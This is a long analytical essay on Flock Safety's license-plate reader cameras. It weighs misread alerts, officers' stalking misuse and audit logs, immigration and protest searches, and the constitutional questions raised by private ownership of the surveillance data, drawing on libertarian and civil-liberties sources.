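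Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, made a similar distinction when Feder interviewed him for The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*. Langley said the system withholds an alert if even one character is uncertain, and that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. According to Flock's website, nine in a million are flagged as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management, a trade magazine, could not verify.

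Both figures count complaints, and an officer who notices that an alert is wrong may ignore it without filing one. If Roseville had reported all 1,011 of its misreads, Flock would have needed to send about 112 million alerts, and receive no other complaints, to keep the rate at nine in a million. Roseville's experience is also hard to reconcile with Langley's safeguard, unless Flock introduced it later or the software often assigned high confidence to misreads.

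### Why accurate cameras can send mostly wrong alerts

Wanted cars are rare, so even a small error rate among all the other cars can produce as many false hits as true ones. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera and 50 of them are wanted. The system flags all 50, but it also flags one in every 2,000 of the other 99,950 cars, which adds about 50 false hits. About half of its hits are then wrong, even though it correctly ignores 99.95 percent of the cars that aren't wanted.

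If an officer compares each photograph with the listed plate and removes nine in ten of the false hits, five false hits remain alongside the 50 true ones. About 9 percent of the remaining hits are then wrong. The table shows two variations on this example.

| Hypothetical case | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Photo check removes nine in ten false hits | 50 | 5 | 9% |
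| Same check, but only 5 cars are wanted | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Same check, but 20 of the 50 false hits come from a bad hot list | 50 | 23 | 32% |

In the last case, an officer who checks the photograph can catch most of the 30 misreads but none of the 20 list errors, because in those the plate on the road matches the plate on the list. To find the list errors, the officer has to call the agency that made the entry.

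The example's numbers don't come from any city, and its error rate is probably too high for most cameras. At 5,500 scans a day, an average Flock camera records 100,000 cars in about 18 days. If five wrong hits per camera remained after checking in that time, 120,000 cameras would produce about a million a month. But the example overstates the cameras' accuracy in one respect, since Roseville's failed to flag some cars that police wanted.

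### Does the software replace the officer's suspicion?

Fox's central charge is that the cameras outsource "reasonable suspicion to flawed software." In Toledo and Sherwood, officers do seem to have treated the alert as enough reason for the stop. The EFF describes an earlier case in which a plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 and none of the officers double-checked before acting.

Alerts also affect how officers behave during a stop. In Los Angeles, an alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, and officers often approach with extreme caution. They used high-risk tactics, which typically involve drawn weapons, in 46 of the 68 alert-based stops that ended in arrests. A driver whose car matches by mistake can face the same tactics.

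Defenders can reply that police made such mistakes without cameras. In 2023 an officer in Frisco, Texas, entered "AZ" for Arizona instead of "AR" when checking an Arkansas plate, and police then held an innocent family at gunpoint. AP's *Texas police officer holds innocent family at gunpoint after making typo* attributes the stop entirely to the officer's error. Neither Fox nor Flock's defenders have figures showing whether stops prompted by alerts are wrongful more often than stops prompted by officers' own checks.

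Cameras have increased the number of plates checked. An officer typing in plates can check only a few of the passing cars, while a camera checks every one, all day. So the cameras could have a lower error rate than officers and still cause more mistaken stops in total. A bad entry in a shared database can also follow a driver from town to town, as Dausman found.

Defenders argue more convincingly that police can catch most errors before they reach a driver. Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the listed plate and to ask the agency that listed it whether it is still wanted. An officer must then read the plate on the actual car and confirm it with dispatch. The department says it never uses an alert as the sole reason for a stop. Its cameras were wrong about ten times a week for two years, and no driver was stopped as a result. In Fox's terms, the software was badly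 flawed, but Roseville did not treat its alerts alone as grounds for suspicion.

Comparing the plates would probably have prevented the stops in Toledo and Sherwood, as well as Feder's. Police in Plymouth had days to look at their photograph, which clearly showed the 10. Jalopnik reports that in Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers held a mother and several children at gunpoint because their Dodge Journey had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from another state.

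A verification rule helps only where police have one and follow it. According to Red Banyan, Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky require police by statute to verify alerts, while California does not. Los Angeles police policy requires only that officers "attempt" to verify an alert. In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint even though dispatch had twice reported that their car was not stolen, according to The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). The department apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

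Verification would not have helped Elser or Isaacs either, because the cameras had read their plates correctly. The remedy in such cases is ordinary detective work, such as watching Elser's truck video before issuing a summons. The claim that verification would cure most errors is therefore plausible for wrong alerts, if police check the list entry as well as the photograph, but much weaker for searches of stored records. Fox is right that some departments act on alerts without using their own judgment, but Roseville shows that police can use the technology without doing so.

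Flock's own remedies mostly concern hot lists. Langley calls the FBI's database archaic and wants entries to expire unless the police renew them. He would also let a department that finds a bad entry request its removal, which would take effect unless the agency that made the entry objected within a day or a week. That would have helped in Feder's case, where the Plymouth police knew the entry was wrong but could not change it. The changes Flock announced in August, which the ACLU (2026) reviewed one by one, dealt with retention, sharing, audits and the reasons officers give for searches. None addressed misread plates or bad entries.

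Flock already lets a department suppress an alert it knows is wrong, but only for itself. Langley said that Plymouth's decision to suppress Feder's plate would not affect Minneapolis, because "local decisions should stay local." But Flock also lets departments share their plate readings across the country. It could show Minneapolis that Plymouth had already stopped the car and cleared the driver, and still let Minneapolis decide whether to suppress the alert.

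## Deliberate misuse: stalking, protest and immigration enforcement

Even when the cameras and hot lists are accurate, an officer can misuse the system to follow a driver. Marci Bakely, of Jefferson, Georgia, could not work out how her former boyfriend, the police chief of a small town 15 miles away, knew when she had been to the doctor, the grocery store or out on a date. She put up cameras at home and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. In July 2024 the chief told her in a text that he had used a "Flock camera" and promised never to look again, but he kept looking for another year. In all, he searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

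The Washington Post told Bakely's story in an August 2 investigation, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In others, they had not said who the target was. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases, a slightly higher proportion than its share of the country's cameras. Other counts from the same weeks, such as the 39 romantic cases and the 41 indicted officers that Cato's writers cited, are based on different criteria, and many of the same officers probably appear in all of them.

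The three Georgia deputies mentioned at the start of Cato's podcast are probably the ones from Bibb County. Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, reported that police had arrested three sheriff's deputies there for stalking people they were in relationships with. The charges also cover other crimes and remain allegations.

Jarrett drew on the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), the fullest public list. It had more than 140 entries when it opened on August 12, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It had 170 two weeks later and 279 by December. That total includes misread plates and wrongful stops, so it is not a count of corrupt officers. Many of the newer entries describe searches from 2024 and 2025, so part of the growth comes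 from people looking harder for cases.

Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 entries in August. Its officers may misuse plate readers more than others do, but the count may also be high because Georgia is one of at least eight states that make such misuse a crime, and its state investigators pursue these cases. Idaho has no such law. After a prosecutor there reported a sheriff to the state attorney general, the sheriff looked up his wife's car several times a day for weeks. The attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime. The sheriff, who said he had been checking the system's reliability, later resigned.

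Penalties elsewhere have varied widely. A former California deputy is serving six years for a stalking campaign that also involved a hidden camera in a bathroom. A Kansas lieutenant got 18 months of probation after he tracked his ex-wife to their children's day care, which she had kept secret from him. Nearly all the officers accused of romantic stalking lost their jobs and faced criminal charges, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, though one Wisconsin deputy left with severance pay.

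### What an audit log can do

Flock's system logs each search with the officer's account, the time, the plate and the reason the officer typed. The results come back at once, and nobody has to approve the request. The log therefore affects an officer's behavior only if somebody reads it or the officer thinks somebody will.

The search log is hard to interpret because officers often enter vague reasons for their searches. Norfolk's officers ran 230,000 searches in two years, about 315 a day. The Institute for Justice found in its lawsuit against the city that three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," made up nearly a third of the reasons they gave. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la," and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, a local group that obtained the logs said 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3 percent had a link to a criminal case. A dishonest officer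 can also enter a plausible reason. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer who allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic labeled his searches "welfare" checks.

Fox argues that logs are "post-facto records of violations rather than active barriers to corruption." Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, likewise says that checking logs might catch some offenders "when the damage has already been done."

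Flock's defenders reply that a log deters officers who know about it and that it helped catch many of the offenders. Garrett Langley, the chief executive, told the Post that the company cannot change human nature but can make sure officers know they will be held accountable. David Ulevitch, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, said police departments would not have disciplined these officers without the company. He also called the number of cases "infinitesimally small." Flock has 140,000 active users, so the 46 known cases come to about one in 3,000. That is a minimum, because it leaves out any officer who has not been caught.

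Fox distinguishes too sharply between recording misuse and preventing it. A speed camera only records speeding, but drivers slow down for it. Fox accepts that the certainty of getting caught deters crime, and there is no reason to think police officers are an exception. A list of offenders can't measure this deterrence because it leaves out the officers who were deterred.

Many officers evidently did not expect to get caught. In Katy, Texas, prosecutors say an officer searched for an ex-partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Hardly anyone would do that from their own account if they believed a supervisor was reading the log, though an Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login as a precaution. A log cannot prevent the first improper search, but if someone had read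 Braselton's log every week, the police chief there would have been stopped before reaching 600 searches.

Ulevitch is right that the logs supplied the evidence, but the people who read them were often outsiders. Only a few of the romantic cases on the Institute for Justice's list began with an internal investigation, and most surfaced after the victims went to the police. In Milwaukee, the victims had looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles the search logs some governments have released. At least a dozen entries in the larger database attribute the discovery to an audit, and nearly as many attribute it to reporters who spotted odd patterns or asked for records. All but two of those audits date from May 2026 or later, when reporters were also going through the logs. This suggests that publishing the logs does more good than just keeping them.

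Internal review works worst when the offender is in charge. Bakely did not feel safe asking for records from the agency her ex-boyfriend led. In August 2025 she asked a judge for a restraining order, but the judge refused because she had no evidence of current stalking, although that evidence was in the log. State agents arrested the chief three months later, and he died before a trial. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and deputy chief both resigned over alleged searches for the chief's ex-wife. In Milwaukee, prosecutors have charged the detective assigned to investigate one officer's misuse of Flock with misusing it himself.

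Software can help agencies review the volume of searches. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans the search log for warning signs, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by an off-duty officer. Flock says the feature led Albany, Georgia, to fire five officers. About one agency in four had turned it on by August. Comparing those agencies with the rest would be a fair test of whether the feature deters misuse, and Flock has the data to do it.

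Without the cameras, the Braselton chief would have had to follow Bakely in person or hide a tracker in her car to learn as much about her, and she was looking for a tracker. Perhaps he would still have tried, since Langley said he "was going to do this, one way or another."

### Searches that the agency wants

Audit logs are meant to catch officers who break their department's rules, so they offer no protection when the department approves of the search. The Texas sheriff's search of 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion was official business, although the Institute for Justice says the deputy ran it at her abusive partner's request.

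Most of the conflict over official searches concerns immigration. Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate federal job, and police in many places may help with it, but a search for that purpose is misuse where a state law or the camera owner's policy forbids it, as in Illinois. In the summer of 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias accused police in Mount Prospect of improperly sharing plate data, as Shaw Local's *Eye On Illinois* (2025) recounts. An audit by his office then found that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois cameras.

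Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, but it later admitted to a "pilot program" with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On August 25, 2025, it announced a pause. The Nation (2026) reported that Border Patrol had direct access to the nationwide network during the pilot. In the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), Michael Soyfer predicted that the pause would change very little, because federal agents could ask local police to run searches for them or lend them a login.

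A Louisville detective gave his Flock login to a Drug Enforcement Administration agent. In Richmond, Virginia, the administrator of the police department's system gave an account to a federal firearms analyst, who used it for immigration searches that department policy prohibited.

Events since the pause mostly support Soyfer's view. In January 2026 police used cameras in Kettering, Ohio, for 184 immigration-related searches, although the local chief had promised this would not happen. Police in Smithfield, Virginia, shared data with the FBI in violation of state law. In Cleveland, a month of logs contained 160 immigration-related searches, months after officials had assured residents that protections were in place, according to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*. So the pause ended the direct access that the pilot had opened, but indirect access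 through local police continued. In August 2026 Matthew Cavedon told his Harvard hosts that the federal government was still a Flock customer, but he did not say which agencies.

Flock cameras can also aid immigration enforcement through alerts, which require no search. The EFF found that police in Sparks, Nevada, receive hot-list alerts from ICE for "immigration violation," despite a department policy against using Flock for immigration enforcement. A local officer who gets such an alert learns where the car is, even without intending to help ICE.

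Flock now promises to exclude places that ban data sharing for immigration or abortion cases from national searches made for those purposes. The New Republic's *The Tech Company Bringing Surveillance Dystopia to Your Town* points out that this filter depends on the reason the officer types. A search labeled "investigation" gets through. The 184 searches in Kettering and the 160 in Cleveland are minimums because they include only searches for which officers gave the real reason.

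Sharing data across state borders makes this worse. In Cavedon's example, an Illinois agency shares its readings with one in Indiana, which is free to pass them to ICE. He also suspects that ICE buys plate data from commercial brokers, but says it is unclear how much.

### Protesters, and a sticker on a red Honda

Police have also searched for protesters. The EFF analyzed ten months of nationwide searches on Flock's system and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests, some of them aimed at known activist groups. Hundreds is a small number for a network in which one city runs 315 searches a day, and some of the searches may have concerned crimes committed at a protest, such as an assault. But Cavedon notes that officers may enter protest monitoring as the purpose of a search, with no crime required.

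In their October article, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon imagine a woman named Maria driving from her home in Dolton, Illinois, to a peaceful protest against immigration policy in Chicago's Grant Park. She has never been arrested and has chatted politely with officers at earlier events. This time, supervisors have told the agents on duty to look out for possible illegal immigrants and "anti-government agitators." Soon after she leaves her driveway, a plate reader photographs her red Honda Accord, reads its bumper sticker, "No human being is illegal," and automatically sends an alert. Maria represents the dissenters Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon believe Flock can now track.

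An officer can already type a description of a truck with a sticker that reads "No Border Wall" and Flock's Freeform search will find it, according to The Daily Wire's *What's Going On With Flock Cameras?*. An automatic alert for such a sticker is still speculative. The alerts that police are known to receive come from lists of wanted plates, and there is no documented case of a political slogan setting one off. But automatic alerts for slogans would require little new technology, since software that can find a slogan on request could also scan for it automatically. The Border Patrol program that Alek Schott's case helped expose already uses software to pick out suspicious driving, as Laperruque describes.

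The agents' instructions are partly conjecture too. Police have searched for activist groups, but an order to treat every driver with a certain opinion as a potential agitator would go much further. Illinois law would also bar police from sharing the reading for immigration enforcement, although the 2025 audit showed that such a law does not always prevent sharing.

A less dramatic version of the story could happen with existing tools. The day after the protest, an officer could search for cars with that sticker near Grant Park and look up the owners in registration records. Nobody would stop Maria on the road, and she would probably never find out. This version is more worrying than the one in the article because it requires only an officer willing to run the search.

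### Watching the people who object

Cavedon argued at Harvard that this kind of surveillance can damage self-government as well as privacy. Residents control the police by asking questions, complaining to the council and voting. If police can watch the people who do those things, they can pressure the public that is supposed to supervise them. He asked whether an agency that is losing a public debate uses persuasion or "underhanded means and surveillance". He expects people on the left and the right to see the danger, because each side has at some point felt mistreated by the government.

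Three cases in the Institute for Justice's database support the argument better than the hypothetical example of Maria does, and none required a sticker alert or federal help. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked a prominent activist who had criticized them and entered "activist recording" as the reason. Police in Lenexa, Kansas, allegedly tracked a writer's movements after a critical column. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies searched more than 100 times for the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them, allegedly in retaliation.

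Jay Stanley of the ACLU adds that federal agents have used plate databases to find the homes of people who observe their operations, and have driven there to intimidate them. That would be a serious abuse, but it may have little to do with cameras. An agent can get a car owner's address from registration records, which police could search long before Flock existed.

Whether drivers in general change their behavior is much less certain. Stephen Ragan of the ACLU of Illinois writes that people who know they are being watched act differently and censor themselves, especially if they hold minority opinions. This is a plausible but general claim about human nature, and Marlow's example of a man who skips his Alcoholics Anonymous meeting was hypothetical. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing attendance at clinics, churches or political meetings before and after a town installs cameras.

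The firmest evidence comes from stalking victims, some of whom began driving their relatives' cars. A Wisconsin deputy whose colleague had searched for her plate 16 times in one day told the Post that she did not leave her house for a week. Eva Galperin of the EFF said that an abuser does not have to watch all the time if the victim believes he could be watching at any moment. But these women knew that a particular man was looking for them and had reason to fear him, while a driver who vaguely knows that cameras exist may not think about them at all.

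The backlash against Flock is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim. People have organized openly against the company, spoken at council meetings and persuaded many cities to drop it, all while its cameras were running. Some others may have stayed away because of the cameras.

### Is abuse inevitable?

Hardly anyone disputes Fox's October claim that someone will always abuse a dragnet database. Galperin also calls abuse inevitable. Langley in effect agrees, saying that "humans make bad decisions," but he draws the opposite conclusion. In an April talk he weighed the misuse against the more than one million investigations that Flock says it supported in a year, and called it "a trade-off that I can make." Bakely, who was harmed by such misuse, had no say in that decision.

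Even if some abuse is certain, rules can probably prevent a good deal of the stalking. An officer who runs hundreds of searches for one plate leaves an obvious pattern that software or an outside reviewer can find within days. The worst cases went on for months because nobody was checking the searches. Fox's prediction would still hold, but a town that catches officers after three searches is much safer than one that catches them after 600.

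Rules have done less to stop searches that an agency wants, because the officer running the search may work in another state, have his chief's approval and enter any reason at all. Truthout's *By Enabling Police Surveillance, Elected Officials Fuel Trump's Agenda*, an opinion piece, argues that Illinois attempted the impossible by encouraging the spread of plate readers while trying to limit who could use the data. "Impossible" goes too far, since an Illinois audit exposed the federal access and helped bring about Flock's pause, but federal agents had already used the data by then. Fox's objection that oversight arrives too late is stronger here than in the stalking cases, where a department can fire the officer and cut off his access, because a city cannot take back what a federal agency has already learned about where someone's car has been.

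## Does it matter that a private company owns the cameras?

Flock is awkward for libertarians to criticize because it is a private company, and they generally think that anyone may photograph a public street and that a business may sell what it makes. The Fourth Amendment, on which Cato's writers rely, restrains only the government, so a man who writes down every plate that passes his house has not searched anyone under it. But Flock's readings mostly serve the police, who can stop and jail people, and taxpayers cover much of the cost. So whether private ownership matters depends on who decides to record the cars and who looks at the records.

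### A shop, a homeowners' association and a city

Suppose a hardware store puts a plate reader in its parking lot and keeps the readings to itself. No government official is involved, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and a shopper who dislikes the camera can go elsewhere. If someone steals a truck from the lot, the store can give the police its footage, as any witness could.

Stores can also pool what they record. In June 2025 Flock announced a Business Network that lets a company add a car to a shared hot list that alerts every subscriber when the car turns up. Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, compares this to the blacklists that once kept union organizers out of work. A shopper can avoid one store more easily than a whole network. Yet anyone a store wrongly lists would have to rely on ordinary private law, such as a defamation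 suit, rather than the Constitution.

It is hard to tell how widely a store's readings are shared. A host of the Harvard podcast asked Matthew Cavedon whether Walmart could use other customers' cameras to find a suspected shoplifter who had left the state. According to the Ash Center transcript, Cavedon replied that someone would have to work through the contracts to find out. He added that a store might share readings with local police, who might share them with immigration agents, even if the store had no interest in immigration.

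A homeowners' association that shares its readings with police is a harder case. The residents may have agreed to the cameras, but visitors and delivery drivers did not. Courts have long allowed police to use what private people give them. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official took part in the theft. The rule changes if the private party is in effect working for the government. To decide this, courts commonly consider whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

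An association that hands over one night's images after a burglary is acting privately under that test. If the police asked it to buy the cameras, helped choose the locations and can search the readings at any hour, it looks much more like an agent of the police. Many associations probably fall between these cases, since they want to protect their own homes and have the police watch the gate.

When a city pays for the cameras and its officers search the data, the supplier is almost the only private part of the arrangement. In Norfolk, the city wanted broad coverage, and its officers run the searches. The Institute for Justice quotes the city's police chief as saying the cameras would make it "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without encountering one.

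Flock itself may also count as part of the government in such a city. Harper (2026) argues this in *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free enterprise. He notes that Flock works under contract to the city, probably earns most of its income from governments, puts cameras on public land and mounts some on police cars. He cites *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), in which the Tenth Circuit ruled that a nonprofit clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images had acted as the government when it opened a man's email.

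Flock's income is the weakest of these points. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it fired employees, although at least 90 percent of its budget came from public funds. The contract is better evidence, because the city hired Flock to record the cars. Peikoff (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that defends property rights, reaches the same conclusion in *A can of spray paint is not an argument*. She says the government collects whatever Flock collects under such a contract.

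Flock says its customers own the data, which supports her argument. That may reassure drivers who fear that Flock will sell their travel history. But if Norfolk owns the readings, they are government records, and the city can't defend its searches by saying that a private company took the pictures.

### Records that a company holds

If a private company does own the records, the government can invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the suspect had already given the company those numbers by dialing them. The Court had ruled similarly on bank records three years earlier.

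According to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), the Trump administration relied on this doctrine in *Chatrie*, arguing that Okello Chatrie had chosen to let Google collect his location. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument, as it had in *Carpenter*. Location data reveals far more than dialed numbers, and people do not share it in the usual sense just by using their phones. Google had also pressed users to turn on the service with a prompt that did not mention how precise it was or that the government might get the data. So private ownership does not by itself settle whether police need a warrant.

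The doctrine fits drivers even less well, because most have no dealings with Flock, while Chatrie had an account with Google. Coin Center, which defends the freedom to use cryptocurrency, adds that people can leave a phone at home but must by law display a plate, and that millions have to drive. The government's better argument is that plates are in public view, which it can make whoever owns the camera.

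Cato's lawyers prefer to ask who owns the records. In their *Chatrie* brief, they argued that property rights "do not dissolve merely because one's records are stored by a third party" (quoted in Root, 2026). They said Chatrie may have owned his location history under Google's user agreements. Cavedon likewise wants judges to look at contracts and privacy laws instead of guessing what society expects to be private.

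Contracts don't help drivers much, since Flock's agreements, which drivers never sign, give the data to its customers. Privacy law may help more. Cavedon says a man who followed someone around Cambridge, Massachusetts, for three months, photographing every stop, could expect a lawsuit. The comparison fits an officer who looks up months of one driver's travels but not a camera that photographs whoever passes, so it supports limiting searches more than removing the cameras.

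### Buying the data

Police can sometimes avoid the question of whether they need a warrant by buying data. A warrant lets them take data a company won't hand over, but a company willing to sell needs no court order. The Supreme Court wrote in *Chatrie* that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, and an agency can argue that a purchase is not a demand. Critics call this practice the data broker loophole. These purchases are now common, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*, but the public knows little about them. US intelligence agencies first reported on their purchases only in September 2026, and Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose its own.

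License-plate data is part of this market. Digital Recognition Network runs plate-scanning cameras across the country, most of them on tow trucks, according to Lexipol, which writes policies for police departments. A police agency with access to such a network can learn where a car has been without installing any cameras. Flock says it does not sell data except for law enforcement purposes, and Lexipol knows of no evidence to the contrary. But Flock has planned to connect its system to commercial brokers so that officers can, in its words, "jump from LPR to person." Stanley calls police purchases from such brokers an end-run around the law.

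The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records from brokers. The House passed it 219 to 199 on April 17, 2024, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 4639* (2024). Police groups attacked the bill the same day in NAPO's *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage of Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale* (2024) for taking away "Constitutionally legal" tools. The Senate never passed it.

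Stanley presents the bill as a way to stop the government from buying people's data, but it would have done little about plate readers. Before the final vote, the House passed an amendment by voice vote that exempted "data generated by a public or private ALPR system," according to the text published by the House Rules Committee. The government could still have bought records of people's cars. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, proposed the amendment, and one of the bill's supporters spoke for it. The supporter argued, in a debate transcribed by Vote Smart, that public information is like something an officer sees in plain view, and that paying someone else to search for it makes no difference.

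In 2026 supporters of a ban on data purchases tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702, the law that lets the National Security Agency collect foreign communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. One proposal, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would bar the federal government from buying Americans' data, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. City police could presumably keep buying it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a narrower bill from Senators Mike Lee and Richard Durbin would also close the data-purchase loophole.

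Section 702 expired in June without a deal to renew it, although court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. In late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, but Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon refused to support renewal without major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). A ban on purchases might still pass as part of a renewal deal, but drivers would benefit only if Congress left out the Higgins exemption.

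### The firm, the customer or the law

Fox does not think private ownership excuses Flock. He writes that "companies that thrive on infringing upon constitutional rights should not be economically viable." He says firm enforcement of the Fourth Amendment, rather than a law aimed at plate readers, should put the company out of business. This would let a libertarian oppose Flock without asking the state to pick which businesses survive. But Fox also welcomes bills aimed at plate readers in the same post, so he evidently would not mind if Congress acted first.

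If courts imposed the limits, Fox's complaint would be mainly about the law. For example, if judges required a warrant for every search of stored readings, cities would pay less for those searches, and Flock would lose business without being punished. It could still sell live alerts for stolen cars. Fox also assumes that Flock's business infringes constitutional rights, but most judges so far have disagreed, and for now the law in most places permits Flock's service.

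Fox also blames the cities that buy the cameras and the officers who act on unverified alerts. Cities bear some responsibility because they sign the contracts and decide how long to keep the readings. When Flock recommended in August that readings be kept for no more than seven days, Robert Frommer called it "window dressing" in a statement from the Institute for Justice (2026), partly because police departments could ignore the recommendation.

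But Flock does more than supply equipment. Coin Center argues that a company building a system for thousands of police departments inevitably influences who gets access, how long data is kept and how agencies share it. Flock's August changes support this argument. Fortune reported that Flock said every police customer would have to turn on its tool for spotting suspicious searches by January 1. If Flock can require that safeguard now, it could have done so earlier, and it bears some responsibility for the stalking that the tool might have caught.

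Libertarians usually expect customers to discipline a company that behaves badly, and this has worked for other products. The doorbell company Ring dropped Flock as a partner in February 2026 after a backlash to a Super Bowl advertisement, according to Reason's *Flock* page. Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices in 2025, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Ring and Google sell to the people whose privacy is at stake, but Flock sells mainly to police, and the drivers it records have no subscription to cancel. Connor O'Keeffe of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, finds it notable that public anger moved a contractor that "does no direct business with the public" (Libertarian Institute's *You Should Feel Good About the Flock Debate* (2026)).

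Drivers can still go to their city councils, and many have succeeded. But a council that cancels its Flock contract can sign with Axon or Motorola the next month. Canceling Flock would protect drivers for longer if the law also limited how police could use its competitors' cameras.

### Why free-market groups disagree

Most of the free-market organizations in this dispute want to restrict the cameras. The R Street Institute, which promotes limited government, titled its article on the Oklahoma case *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once*, which suggests that it sympathizes with the cameras' critics. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, also opposes Flock. The Manhattan Institute, which describes itself as a free-market think tank, is the main exception.

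| Organization or writer | What should happen to the cameras | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Justice | Stay, with a warrant for most searches of past travel | Company promises are no substitute for a judge |
| Reason Foundation | Stay, with a warrant | A police department cannot adequately check itself |
| Peikoff, Pacific Legal Foundation | Stay, but delete most readings within a day | Keeping everyone's records resembles a general warrant |
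| Coin Center | Need legal limits, which it leaves open | Drivers cannot opt out |
| Mangual, Manhattan Institute | Stay, with rules against misuse | Nobody has a right not to be photographed in public |

The Institute for Justice has drafted a model law whose rules cover police access to any database of photos, videos or plate data, whoever owns it. A city could not avoid the rules by searching a private company's records instead of its own. The draft also bans the sale of historical location data to private parties. For a free-market group, restricting what a business may sell is a bigger step than requiring a warrant.

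Coin Center, drawing on its work on money, worries that early rulings in favor of small camera networks will lead people to assume that much larger ones are constitutional too. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks keep and report records of their customers' transactions, when the law's reach was fairly modest. The government later expanded it greatly, and people assumed that the larger version was also constitutional.

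Fox and Peikoff differ from the Manhattan Institute over what the government may do to innocent people to protect citizens from crime. They share some ground on the need for that protection. The institute regards safety from crime as a liberty that government owes its citizens, and libertarians who accept any government usually want it to protect people and their property. Both sides can agree that a car thief violates the owner's rights. Fox wants criminals caught, and Peikoff credits the cameras with finding missing children.

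In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between a government that tries to minimize rights violations, whoever commits them, and one that treats rights as limits on its own conduct. On the first view, a search that wrongs a few drivers could be justified if it prevented enough thefts. Fox holds the second view, under which the government is responsible for its own unconstitutional searches but not for thefts the police fail to prevent, which are the thief's wrong. This is why Peikoff can admit that deleting readings after a day would leave some crimes unsolved and call the loss "a cost of freedom."

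The Manhattan Institute, however, can accept Nozick's limits because it denies that the cameras cross them. Mangual, in *The Silent Side Of Flock Cameras Saving Lives*, says people have no right to avoid being photographed in public, "whether by private citizens or by the government." He points to activists who film strangers to provoke a call to the police, and says the officers then have to admit that filming is legal. He adds that New York police have used plate readers since 2006, and he sees no freedom that New Yorkers have lost as a result.

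They therefore disagree about whether the government may do whatever a private photographer may do. Mangual's example of the activists doesn't show that it may, because the First Amendment protects them from the government and gives the police no matching right to film the public. As Harper points out about Kansas, a private photographer also can't make people put license plates on their cars or arrest them for leaving the plates off. Mangual could still be right that photographing cars isn't a search, but he would need another argument for letting officers look through the photographs later.

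Whether people see Flock as a business or as a branch of the police also affects where they place the burden of proof. Mangual says governments should not ban a technology because of harms that have not yet happened. Free-market writers often say this in defense of private inventions, where a mistake loses the company its customers. O'Keeffe instead puts the burden on the government, praising voters who refuse it any power they wouldn't trust their political enemies to use.

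### Is it wrong to saw down a camera?

Libertarians who defend property rights have to address the destruction of Flock's cameras. Peikoff condemns the people responsible, writing that they answer "a claimed rights violation with an established one." She says a man facing charges for spray-painting a camera could have sued instead. She prefers the legal protest of the Florida man with the pool skimmer.

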